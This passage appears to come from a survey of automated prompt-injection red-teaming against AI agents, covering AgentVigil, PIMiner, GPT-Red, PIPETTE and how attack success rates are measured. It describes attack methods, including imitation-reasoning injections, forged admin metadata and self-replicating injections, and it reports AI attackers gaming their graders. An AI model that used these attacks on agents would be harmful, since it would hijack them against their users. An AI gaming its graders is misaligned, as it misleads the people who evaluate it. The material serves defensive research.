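A search can also improve on independent attempts when its only feedback is whether each attack worked. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapts fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs. The tool starts with a collection of attack templates, called seeds, with blanks for the user's task and the attacker's goal. In each round it picks a seed and has a small language model shorten it, expand it, rephrase it, combine it with another seed or write something similar. It then tries the result on a sample of tasks and adds it to the collection.

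A seed's score is its attack success rate (ASR) over those tasks, plus a bonus for breaking tasks that no earlier seed had broken. The bonus gives the search more information than a count of successes alone, and it favours seeds that break new tasks.

Each new seed requires many runs of the target agent, so it matters which one the tool alters next. AgentVigil records which seeds came from which in a tree and chooses among them by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The standard rule picks the seed with the highest value of

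$$U_i = q_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $q_i$ is the seed's score, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has visited that branch, $N$ is the total number of visits and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the search has neglected. For example, take $c = 0.5$ and 20 visits in total. A seed with a score of 0.6 and ten visits has a value of 0.87, while one with a score of 0.4 and two visits has a value of 1.01. The search tries the second seed, even though its score is lower.

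On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the target, the benchmark's hand-written attacks succeeded 38% of the time. AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded 63% of the time, and ten rounds of search raised this to 71%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better templates. The search contributed more on a set of web-browsing tasks, where it raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 54% to 70%. It also needed good starting templates. When the search started from AgentDojo's own attacks, it stopped improving after about four rounds.

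The attacks worked on new tasks but only on some new models. Wang and colleagues took the five best seeds from the o3-mini search and counted a task as broken if any of the five worked. On tasks that the search had not used, these seeds broke 65% with o3-mini, compared with 34% for the hand-written attacks. They also did better with GPT-4o-mini, at 43% compared with 28%. But they did worse than the hand-written attacks with GPT-4o (19% compared with 25%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4% compared with 8%).

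### PIMiner: carrying lessons to new targets

PIMiner, an attacker that *Agent Against Agent* introduced in August 2026, is designed to store what it learns in a form that works on other models. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the attacks, and the lessons go into a library of text files without changing any model's weights. Each file covers one attack strategy and records the models and tasks the strategy suits, a general template, examples that worked and the conditions under which it fails.

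For each test case, a second model reads summaries of the strategy files and picks up to three. The attacker has ten attempts, and before each one it can consult three kinds of memory: the chosen files, a digest of its experience with other cases from the same test, and a full record of its earlier attempts at this case. After the last case, another model updates the library. It adds a file if an attack worked in a way that no existing strategy describes, and it narrows a strategy's stated scope if the strategy keeps failing.

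PIMiner built its library from 20 AgentDojo cases and 20 IPIArena cases, using four target models: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. IPIArena is a benchmark drawn from a public injection competition. The table gives PIMiner's attack success rate with up to ten attempts per case (ASR@10).

| Target | IPIArena (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
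| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are all 2025 models, and their successors may do better. PIMiner had trained against Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not the other three. The test sets are also very small. PIMiner broke 13 of the 21 IPIArena cases on GPT-5.1, which is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 79%, and it succeeded only once on each benchmark against Claude Opus 4.5.

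PIMiner's library seems to hold knowledge that other attackers can use. Adding it to an older search method raised the ASR from 14% to 52%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks and GPT-4o-mini as the target. In a separate test on four models that PIMiner had not trained against, the library and the digest of other cases together added 18 to 20 percentage points to an attacker that remembered only the current case.

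PIMiner is competitive with trained attackers. On AgentDojo, its ASR@10 on GPT-5-nano was 53%, compared with 38% for PISmith, which trains a new attacker for each target. On GPT-4.1-nano, PIMiner reached 63% and PISmith 81%. Building PIMiner's library cost about $20 in target query fees, whereas its developers estimate that reinforcement learning against a model such as GPT-5 can cost more than $100. The $20 excludes the cost of running Claude Opus 4.7, which they assume the tester already has through a subscription.

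### An attacker for OpenAI's browser

A developer testing its own model can give the attacker much richer feedback. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker for Atlas's browser agent, which clicks and types on websites for its user. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning and also let it send drafts to a simulator while reasoning about an attack. The simulator ran the browser agent on each draft and returned the agent's complete reasoning and actions. The attacker could revise its draft several times before submitting a final version.

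OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over outsiders' attackers because only OpenAI can see the agent's full reasoning. An outsider who sees a refusal learns only that the attack failed, while the reasoning may also show whether the agent recognised the injection or never reached that part of the page.

The attacker found injections that led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before or after this training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

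### GPT-Red: what the attacker can change and see

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this approach to many kinds of agent. OpenAI started with the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it as an attacker with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. Wallace and colleagues say this is the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI did this partly because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

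GPT-Red can change only one tool result, or a few files that carry no special authority, such as downloaded market reports. It can't change the user's standing instructions or how the agent's tools work. An attacker that could rewrite the agent's entire input would succeed easily, but its attacks would provide little evidence about real risks.

It also sees only part of the target's run, usually the user's latest message and the original text that it will alter. To learn more, it has to query the target, and the number of queries is limited. It writes a draft to a file and submits the file through a tool that puts the draft in its assigned place and runs the target. The tool may return a record of everything the target did, comments from judge models and, often, the log-likelihoods of the target's tokens.

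Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, give a loss that an attacker can minimise if it can obtain or estimate such probabilities. If an attack works on practice case $i$ with probability $p_i$, the loss over $n$ cases is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

Suppose a revision raises an attack's probability of success from 0.1% to 1%. The loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6, but a tester who sees only whether each attempt succeeded would probably not notice the improvement, because the attack still almost always fails.

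GPT-Red can also write and run code in a terminal. In one example, it wrote a short program that tested five versions of an attack five times each, and it used the results to choose its final submission.

### Training both sides at once

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and its target models learn at the same time. Each iteration has seven steps:

1. The training software picks an environment, consisting of a conversation and a set of files, and a target model.
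2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. It also supplies whatever the attacker is allowed to know.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the target and submits a final attack. The software discards the practice runs.
4. The software checks that the attack and the environment are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
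5. The software inserts the attack and resumes the target's run from that point.
6. It scores the attacker on whether it achieved its goal, and the target on whether it resisted and still completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The scoring in the sixth step stops the target from winning by refusing everything. An email assistant that never reads email is safe from injections but useless. For the same reason, the scoring usually isn't zero-sum.

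The check in the fourth step matters because training an attacker only on success also rewards cheating, such as breaking the format of a tool result or writing an attack that no real adversary could deliver. Ordinary code catches some of these attacks, and language models catch others. For jailbreaks, the software also rejects requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

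Attackers still find loopholes in the grading. In one task, the target's instructions banned emojis and symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit such ambiguities. A developer may learn more from these successes about the test than about the model.

In a smaller self-play experiment, the attacker's success rate rose when it discovered a strategy and dipped when the target learned to resist it. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the developer's instructions and only later used imitation-reasoning attacks, in which planted text resembles the target's own private reasoning. The target may mistake such text for a conclusion it has already reached and act on it. Targets trained through self-play became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker,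 even one that could test and revise its attacks.

When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it became good at beating its target but worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on one kind of attack. This fits Tava's finding that attacks lose variety faster when the target stays fixed.

Self-play didn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker with a single opponent still often settled on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI then used several target models, each robust to different kinds of attack. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker does better if it uses its queries to find each target's weaknesses. In an early run with nine fixed targets, the attacker learned to adapt its approach to each target, and attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

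### How well does GPT-Red attack?

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios it had not trained on, taken from the public injection competition. They removed the human competitors' attacks and had GPT-Red or GPT-5.5 write new ones. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without querying the target and considerably better when it could query it, and GPT-Red did better still. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures as 84% of scenarios for GPT-Red and 13% for human testers.

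Part of GPT-Red's lead over the humans comes from its access to the target and the number of attempts it can make, since GPT-5.5 improved so much just from being able to query it. Training accounts for the rest, as GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries. The comparison leaves out some of what human testers do, because the scenarios and goals were already set. Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

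GPT-Red had less information about its target in a test on a real system. An AI agent from the company Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to make the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three. The successful attack on the real machine used false metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

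The third test used ten tasks in which the attacker tried to extract data from a coding agent running GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker could choose which task to try next and apply what it learned from the others. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each made three runs and progressed at a similar rate on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to complete harder ones. An ordinary frontier model with a good testing tool may therefore be enough for a developer who wants to find a few simple weaknesses.

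Outside researchers can't repeat these tests. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026), OpenAI keeps the model in-house.

### What training on the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its production models since GPT-5.2, and for GPT-5.6 it used GPT-Red itself. Wallace and colleagues ranked groups of attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded from training one dataset from each domain (such as web search) and everything involving agentic coding, in which the agent edits files and runs programs.

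On these held-out attacks and domains, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test set. This is substantial progress, since the test attacks were stronger than those in training and some came from a kind of work left out of the robustness training. On the hardest set, however, nearly half the attacks still worked.

GPT-5.6 did much better when GPT-Red attacked it afresh in the competition scenarios, with an ASR below 4%, lower than for any earlier model in the comparison. This figure is an average over attempts, so GPT-Red may have broken a larger share of the scenarios at least once. But the test left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products, which would stop some attacks. Once Wallace and colleagues had corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition.

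The largest improvement was against imitation-reasoning attacks in chat, where robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 was trained on the instruction hierarchy but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker. The two models differ in other ways, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not account for the whole gain. The test attacks came from an attacker that specialised in this one strategy, so the result is good evidence that training can fix a known weakness but weaker evidence that it can fix unknown ones.

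Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks. The robustness figures therefore provide the least evidence about these attacks.

### PIPETTE: more successful attacks can be worse training data

If training on attacks makes a model more robust, a better attacker should produce a better defence. In *PIPETTE*, published in November 2026, He and colleagues tested this. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against two small open-weight models on 560 AgentDyn cases and collected every successful attack. They then trained the models on each collection and tested them on 40 AgentDojo cases with three kinds of attack that were not in the training data. Two of these were adaptive searches of up to about 250 attempts per case.

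On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training cases and RL-Hammer on 33%. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the model's worst attack success rate across the three tests was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's attacks also produced the less robust model in two of the other three comparisons, but each of those three differed by only one or two of the 40 test cases. The evidence that a more successful attacker's attacks can be worse for training therefore comes mainly from the difference between 47.5% and 27.5%.

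He and colleagues think the cause is a lack of variety. A model that trains on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick. PIPETTE's attacker therefore earns a bonus for new strategies. A language model first describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then finds a small set of components that can be combined to reproduce most of these descriptions. When a new attack arrives, another model rates how fully the known components explain it, which gives an explainability score $ES$ between 0 and 1. The bonus is

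$$r_{\text{cov}} = r_{\text{atk}}\,(1 - ES)$$

where $r_{\text{atk}}$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A successful attack that the components explain almost completely, with a score of 0.9, earns a bonus of 0.1. One with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. The software regularly rebuilds the set of components, so a new strategy stops earning much once the attacker has used it for a while.

In the same experiment on the two small models, training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest worst-case ASR in all four comparisons, between 2.5% and 20%. But PIPETTE also found more successful attacks than the other two methods, so the variety of its attacks may not be the only reason.

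Ordinary training on attacks also reduced performance on normal tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of AgentDojo's normal tasks before training, but only 15% after it learned to imitate good responses to RL-Hammer's attacks. Reinforcement learning lowered the figure less, to 30%. One likely reason for this drop is that reinforcement learning gives the whole run a single score. An agent that ignores the injection but stops before finishing the task gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker, and the score doesn't identify which steps were wrong.

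PIPETTE adds a score for each token. During training, the researchers know exactly where the injection is. They let the agent respond normally, then calculate how probable each token $y_j$ of its response would have been under two different hints. One hint, $z^+$, tells the agent to ignore the injection, and the other, $z^-$, tells it to obey. The score is

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j) = \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid H, z^{+}, y_{<j})}{\pi(y_j \mid H, z^{-}, y_{<j})}$$

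where $\pi$ is the agent's own probability, $H$ is its input with the injection and $y_{<j}$ is the response so far. Tokens that belong to the user's task tend to score above zero, and tokens that belong to the attacker's tend to score below. With this addition, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41% of normal tasks after training, slightly more than before.

He et al. used the two adaptive searches to compare the full method with earlier defences. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) branches out from promising attacks and drops weak ones, while the genetic search evolves a varied pool of candidates. The table gives the share of the 40 cases that each search broke.

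| Model and training | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added defence | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added defence | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's original training | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

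These are large reductions, but a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks, and He and colleagues say that a search with a larger budget might succeed more often. Training also made the Qwen3.6-27B agent less likely to complete the user's task under attack by TAP. It did so in 87.5% of cases, down from 97.5% before training.

### Does training on found attacks protect against new ones?

GPT-5.6 gives the best evidence that training against a tool's attacks also protects a model from attacks it wasn't trained on. It resisted attacks in agentic coding, which its robustness training left out, and attacks written by people, which suggests it hadn't just memorised GPT-Red's attacks. PIPETTE's models also resisted searches not used in their training, on user tasks from a different benchmark, although the two benchmarks share some tools. Shi and colleagues, who trained Gemini 2.5 on injections,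 say that with enough care, such training needn't make a model noticeably worse at other work.

The main argument against relying on training is that nobody can list every possible attack. Shi and colleagues conclude from this that training improves resistance to known attacks but can't establish that a model is robust. They also found that defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks often failed when the attacker adapted the attacks slightly to the defence. SecOPD, one of the defences that He and colleagues tested, fits this pattern. Prewritten attacks succeeded against it in only 0.5% of AgentDojo cases on average, but the genetic search succeeded in 30%.

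The tests on GPT-5.6 have a similar weakness, because most of the held-out attacks came from GPT-Red or other attackers that OpenAI trained. These attacks may share patterns that GPT-5.6 has learned to recognise. An independent attacker, the one that Yin and colleagues trained on a sequence of targets, later succeeded in most of its single attempts on GPT-5.6-Luna but rarely on GPT-5.6-Sol. Yin and colleagues used different tasks and trained their attacker directly against Luna, so their results don't contradict OpenAI's, but they show that robustness to one strong attacker doesn't guarantee robustness to another.

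New kinds of attack also continue to appear. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, 2026). In simulations, agents that read such an injection copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against this behaviour.

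On balance, training on varied attacks, and to a lesser extent on any found attacks, protects against more than the attacks in the training set, but a determined attacker can still search for attacks that the training missed. The developer therefore has to repeat the search on the trained model. Wallace et al. expect this to become a cycle in which each more robust model helps to train a stronger attacker. The cycle could stall if the model becomes so robust that the attacker finds no successful attacks to learn from. He et al. suspect that this would happen if they ran PIPETTE a second time with a fresh attacker, and they left repeated rounds for future work. Self-play makes a stall less likely because the attacker improves along with its targets.

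Google and OpenAI both use other defences alongside training. Shi and colleagues recommend defences at every layer, from the model to the application and the hardware. OpenAI uses its attacker's findings to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the Atlas agent, and has the agent ask for the user's confirmation before certain important actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase.

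## What does an attack success rate show, and what does it leave out?

An attack success rate (ASR) can measure the share of single attempts that succeed, like ASR@1, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, like ASR@10. A scenario combines an agent, a user task and an attacker's goal. The same test can give a very low rate by attempts and a high rate by scenarios.

### One attempt or a hundred

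The best-of-$N$ formula, $1-(1-s)^N$, connects the two counts when attempts are independent. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who can send a hundred emails has a 63% chance of at least one success, and the chance rises to 98% after 392 attempts.

Scenarios also differ in difficulty. If scenario $i$ breaks with probability $s_i$ per attempt, the expected share of $m$ scenarios that break within $k$ attempts is

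$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-s_i)^k\right]$$

Two models with the same 1% attack success rate per attempt can differ widely under repeated attack. If one model has a 1% chance of failing in every scenario, 100 attempts on each scenario break 63% of them. If the other always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest, 100 attempts on each break only 1%. Real models fall somewhere in between. The curriculum attacker that Yin and colleagues trained succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts on GPT-5.6-Terra. If every scenario had been equally hard, ten attempts on each would have broken 87% of them. They broke 45%, so the successes were concentrated in the easier scenarios.

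Comparing a one-attempt rate with a many-attempt rate can make an ordinary method look excellent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak study that reported attack success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study's method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising one, while the rival generated only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, single responses succeeded about 20% of the time under almost all sampling settings. The high rates came from taking many samples under settings that made the responses more varied.

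They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the small Llama 2 chat model 50 times each. At least one of the 50 responses succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. A new attack method should therefore have to beat plain requests repeated the same number of times.

The ranking of two attacks can reverse when the number of responses each can draw changes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that wraps it in science fiction. The rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could draw up to 25 responses and the science-fiction attack only one. With five responses each, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower. Part of this change may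 have come from running one rewriting search instead of five in parallel.

### What zero successes prove

If the true success rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero successes in 300 attempts put the attack success rate below about 1%. Medical statisticians worked out this bound in 1983 for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to red teaming. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a success.

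Attempts have to be independent to count as separate evidence. Ten attempts on each of 30 scenarios make 300 attempts, but if the scenario largely decides the outcome, they provide little more evidence than 30 independent attempts would. Zero successes in 30 independent attempts suggest only that the success rate is below about 10%.

The bound also covers only attacks from the same source. PISmith and RL-Hammer each made 5,600 attempts on GPT-5.6-Terra in the AgentDyn test and never succeeded. If those attempts were independent, each attacker's success rate was below about 0.05%. The curriculum attacker's rate on the same test cases was more than 300 times that limit. Both results can hold because an attacker that adapts to its target draws from a different set of attacks.

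How much a failed attack should reassure us depends on the attacker. Kaur illustrates this with made-up rates. If an attacker that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the attacker instead breaks 85% of safe models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. An attack success rate measured on one model doesn't show which of these two attackers was used.

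### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences using attacks adapted to each one, as an attacker who knew the defence could do. Most of the defences had reported ASRs near zero, but the adapted attacks raised the ASR above 90% for most of the 12.

Three of the defences change the prompt, for instance by marking which text the model should trust. Three others train the model on attacks, four add a separate detector, and two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, one of these two, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON flags them as the result of an injection.

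Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack:

- The reinforcement learning attacker revised each attack up to five times in a session, seeing the target's output and a score each time, and GRPO updated its weights across sessions.
- The search attacker kept a pool of promising attacks, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them and used a critic model's scores to choose among them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
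- More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes.
- A method that uses the model's gradients to choose tokens attacked one defence.

The table gives results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. "Fixed" is the benchmark's standard hand-written attack, and "search" is the share of scenarios that the search attacker broke.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed / search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed / search |
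|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who used only that attack would have found nothing to fix. Similarly, Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attacker reached 96%.

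Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt defences add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting lowered the search attacker's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The defence may only have made a successful attack take more searching, since the search ran once per scenario and Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget to raise the rate. Some defences also made models worse at ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks without a defence and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard.

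The reinforcement learning attacker reached 98% to 100% against three defences outside the table. This doesn't show that it is better than search, because Nasr and colleagues never ran the two against the same defence. They did compare search with people on 29 scenarios. Search broke 69% of them, and the human competitors together broke all of them. Three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than search. Much of the crowd's advantage therefore came from its size, since many people tried each scenario and search had only one run.

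### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for individual models from a larger competition, which the security company Gray Swan ran for three weeks in late 2025. In it, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with ordinary tools, 15 in coding and 8 in which the agent operated a screen. Each participant saw the models under random names, so people could not choose targets by reputation. Later tests of PIMiner and GPT-Red used the competition's scenarios.

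An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action and its final reply didn't reveal this. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent checking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Code checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model graded the reply.

Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate from attempts, so a working attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

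Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The same models look much weaker when the results are counted by scenario. Excluding a short opening round of four scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro was broken in all 37 remaining scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Participants also kept succeeding at a roughly steady pace, so they would probably have had more successes in a longer contest.

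Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks often failed when rerun on the same model they had succeeded against, so a single success shows that an attack can work but is weak evidence that it works reliably.

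All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to the AI company Reflection's report on its own model, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### People or programs?

The strongest argument for using human testers is that they find weaknesses that automated tools miss. Nasr and colleagues tried human testers and the search attacker on a shared set of scenarios, and the humans broke all of them, including the 31% that the search attacker failed to break.

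The main arguments for automated testing are its lower cost and its consistency. A program can put the same effort into every scenario and repeat the test on each new version of a model. People choose where to spend their time, which distorts their success rates. In a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the PromptGuard detector, compared with 9.3% without it. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions or because they got better with practice, since the detector is unlikely to have made the agent easier to hijack.

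*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that participants in a set of hacking challenges succeeded 69.5% of the time when they used automation and 47.6% when they worked by hand. Only 3% to 5% used automation, and those who did may have been more skilled to begin with. Working by hand did better on some challenges that required reasoning about complicated context.

Nasr and colleagues judged in October 2025 that expert humans were still often stronger attackers than programs. By July 2026, GPT-Red was doing better than human testers on the Gray Swan scenarios. Programs are now the better choice for measuring known kinds of attack and for tracking a model over time. Human testers are still useful for inventing scenarios and for checking whether a program's successes are real.

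### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a judge recognises a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly passes a share $f$ of the failures. If the true rate is $\alpha$, the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{measured ASR} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In their example, attacks on both models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. But the measured success rate is 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first and misses more successes on the second.

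False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, and a judge catches 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate will be 5.9%. About 85% of the attacks counted as successes will actually have failed. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, independently each time, then after 100 attempts on each scenario it will have marked 63% of unbreakable scenarios as broken.

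*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this problem in real jailbreak tests. Human labellers examined 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and agreed with the judge on only 1,437. Other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses. This result overstates how often the judges err in general, because the sample contains only responses that one judge had already marked as harmful. But these are the responses that an attack success rate counts as successes. In one comparison, an attack based on mass sampling had the highest rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

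Judges can also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled responses. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones, while a specialised classifier caught 97% but raised more false alarms than most of them. The largest disagreement between judges comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases put the attack's success rate at 96.0%, while a language model that read the answers put it at 2.7%. Many of the replies that the first judge counted as successes had only translated the request back into English.

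Injection tests often use code to judge whether an attack succeeded, as AgentDojo does, but the attack success rate (ASR) is misleading if the code checks the wrong thing. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark that recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. Many legitimate tasks needed the same tool, so agents that ignored the injection and did their job counted as hijacked. This rule gave an ASR of 21.7% across 258 runs, but the rate was 1.2% when Shaw also checked what the agent had done with the tool.

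*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that exact matching misses real successes and makes attack success rates too low. For example, AgentDojo's code records a failure if the agent tries to send the attacker money but gets the account number wrong. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore reports a second, relaxed rate that also counts attempted harmful actions.

Attackers also learn to exploit flaws in the judge, as GPT-Red did. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, an attacker that was supposed to make a model output a particular phrase learned to repeat the phrase many times. This made the model likely to echo it, which raised the score without testing the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

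### Attacks that never arrive, and attackers with too much power

Some attacks fail because they never reach the model. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, mismatched labels for where to put the injections kept 39 of the 43 from reaching the agent, but the software still counted them as attempts. One open-weight model had a reported ASR of 62.8%, but with all the injections in place and a stricter success check, it read 41 of the 43 and followed none. *MetaPI* (2026) reports two rates, one for all attacks and one that excludes those that never reached their place in the agent's input.

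A test can also give the attacker powers that no outsider would have. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) re-examined Agent Security Bench, which forced the attacker's tool into the test. When the tool was no longer forced in, the ASR on GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Participants in the Gray Swan contest also had an advantage, because they saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess or find out. But they had only one turn with the agent, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over several turns.

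The ASR also depends on the target's settings. *Render Before Reading* found an ASR of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 under the standard instructions, often because the agent put off financial actions that weren't fully specified. The researchers therefore told it to act without asking for clarification. Whether this makes the test fairer depends on whether the real product lets the agent ask.

Most of these tests also leave out the product's other safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off their filters, so their rates apply only to the models. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead measures whether harmful responses get through the whole system, and what each attempt costs. Nasr and colleagues got past all four detectors they tried, so testers can't assume that filters would have stopped the attacks. Gray Swan is now running a bug bounty on the agent software that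 companies deploy, which should give a better idea of the risk to users.

### What a comparable rate has to state

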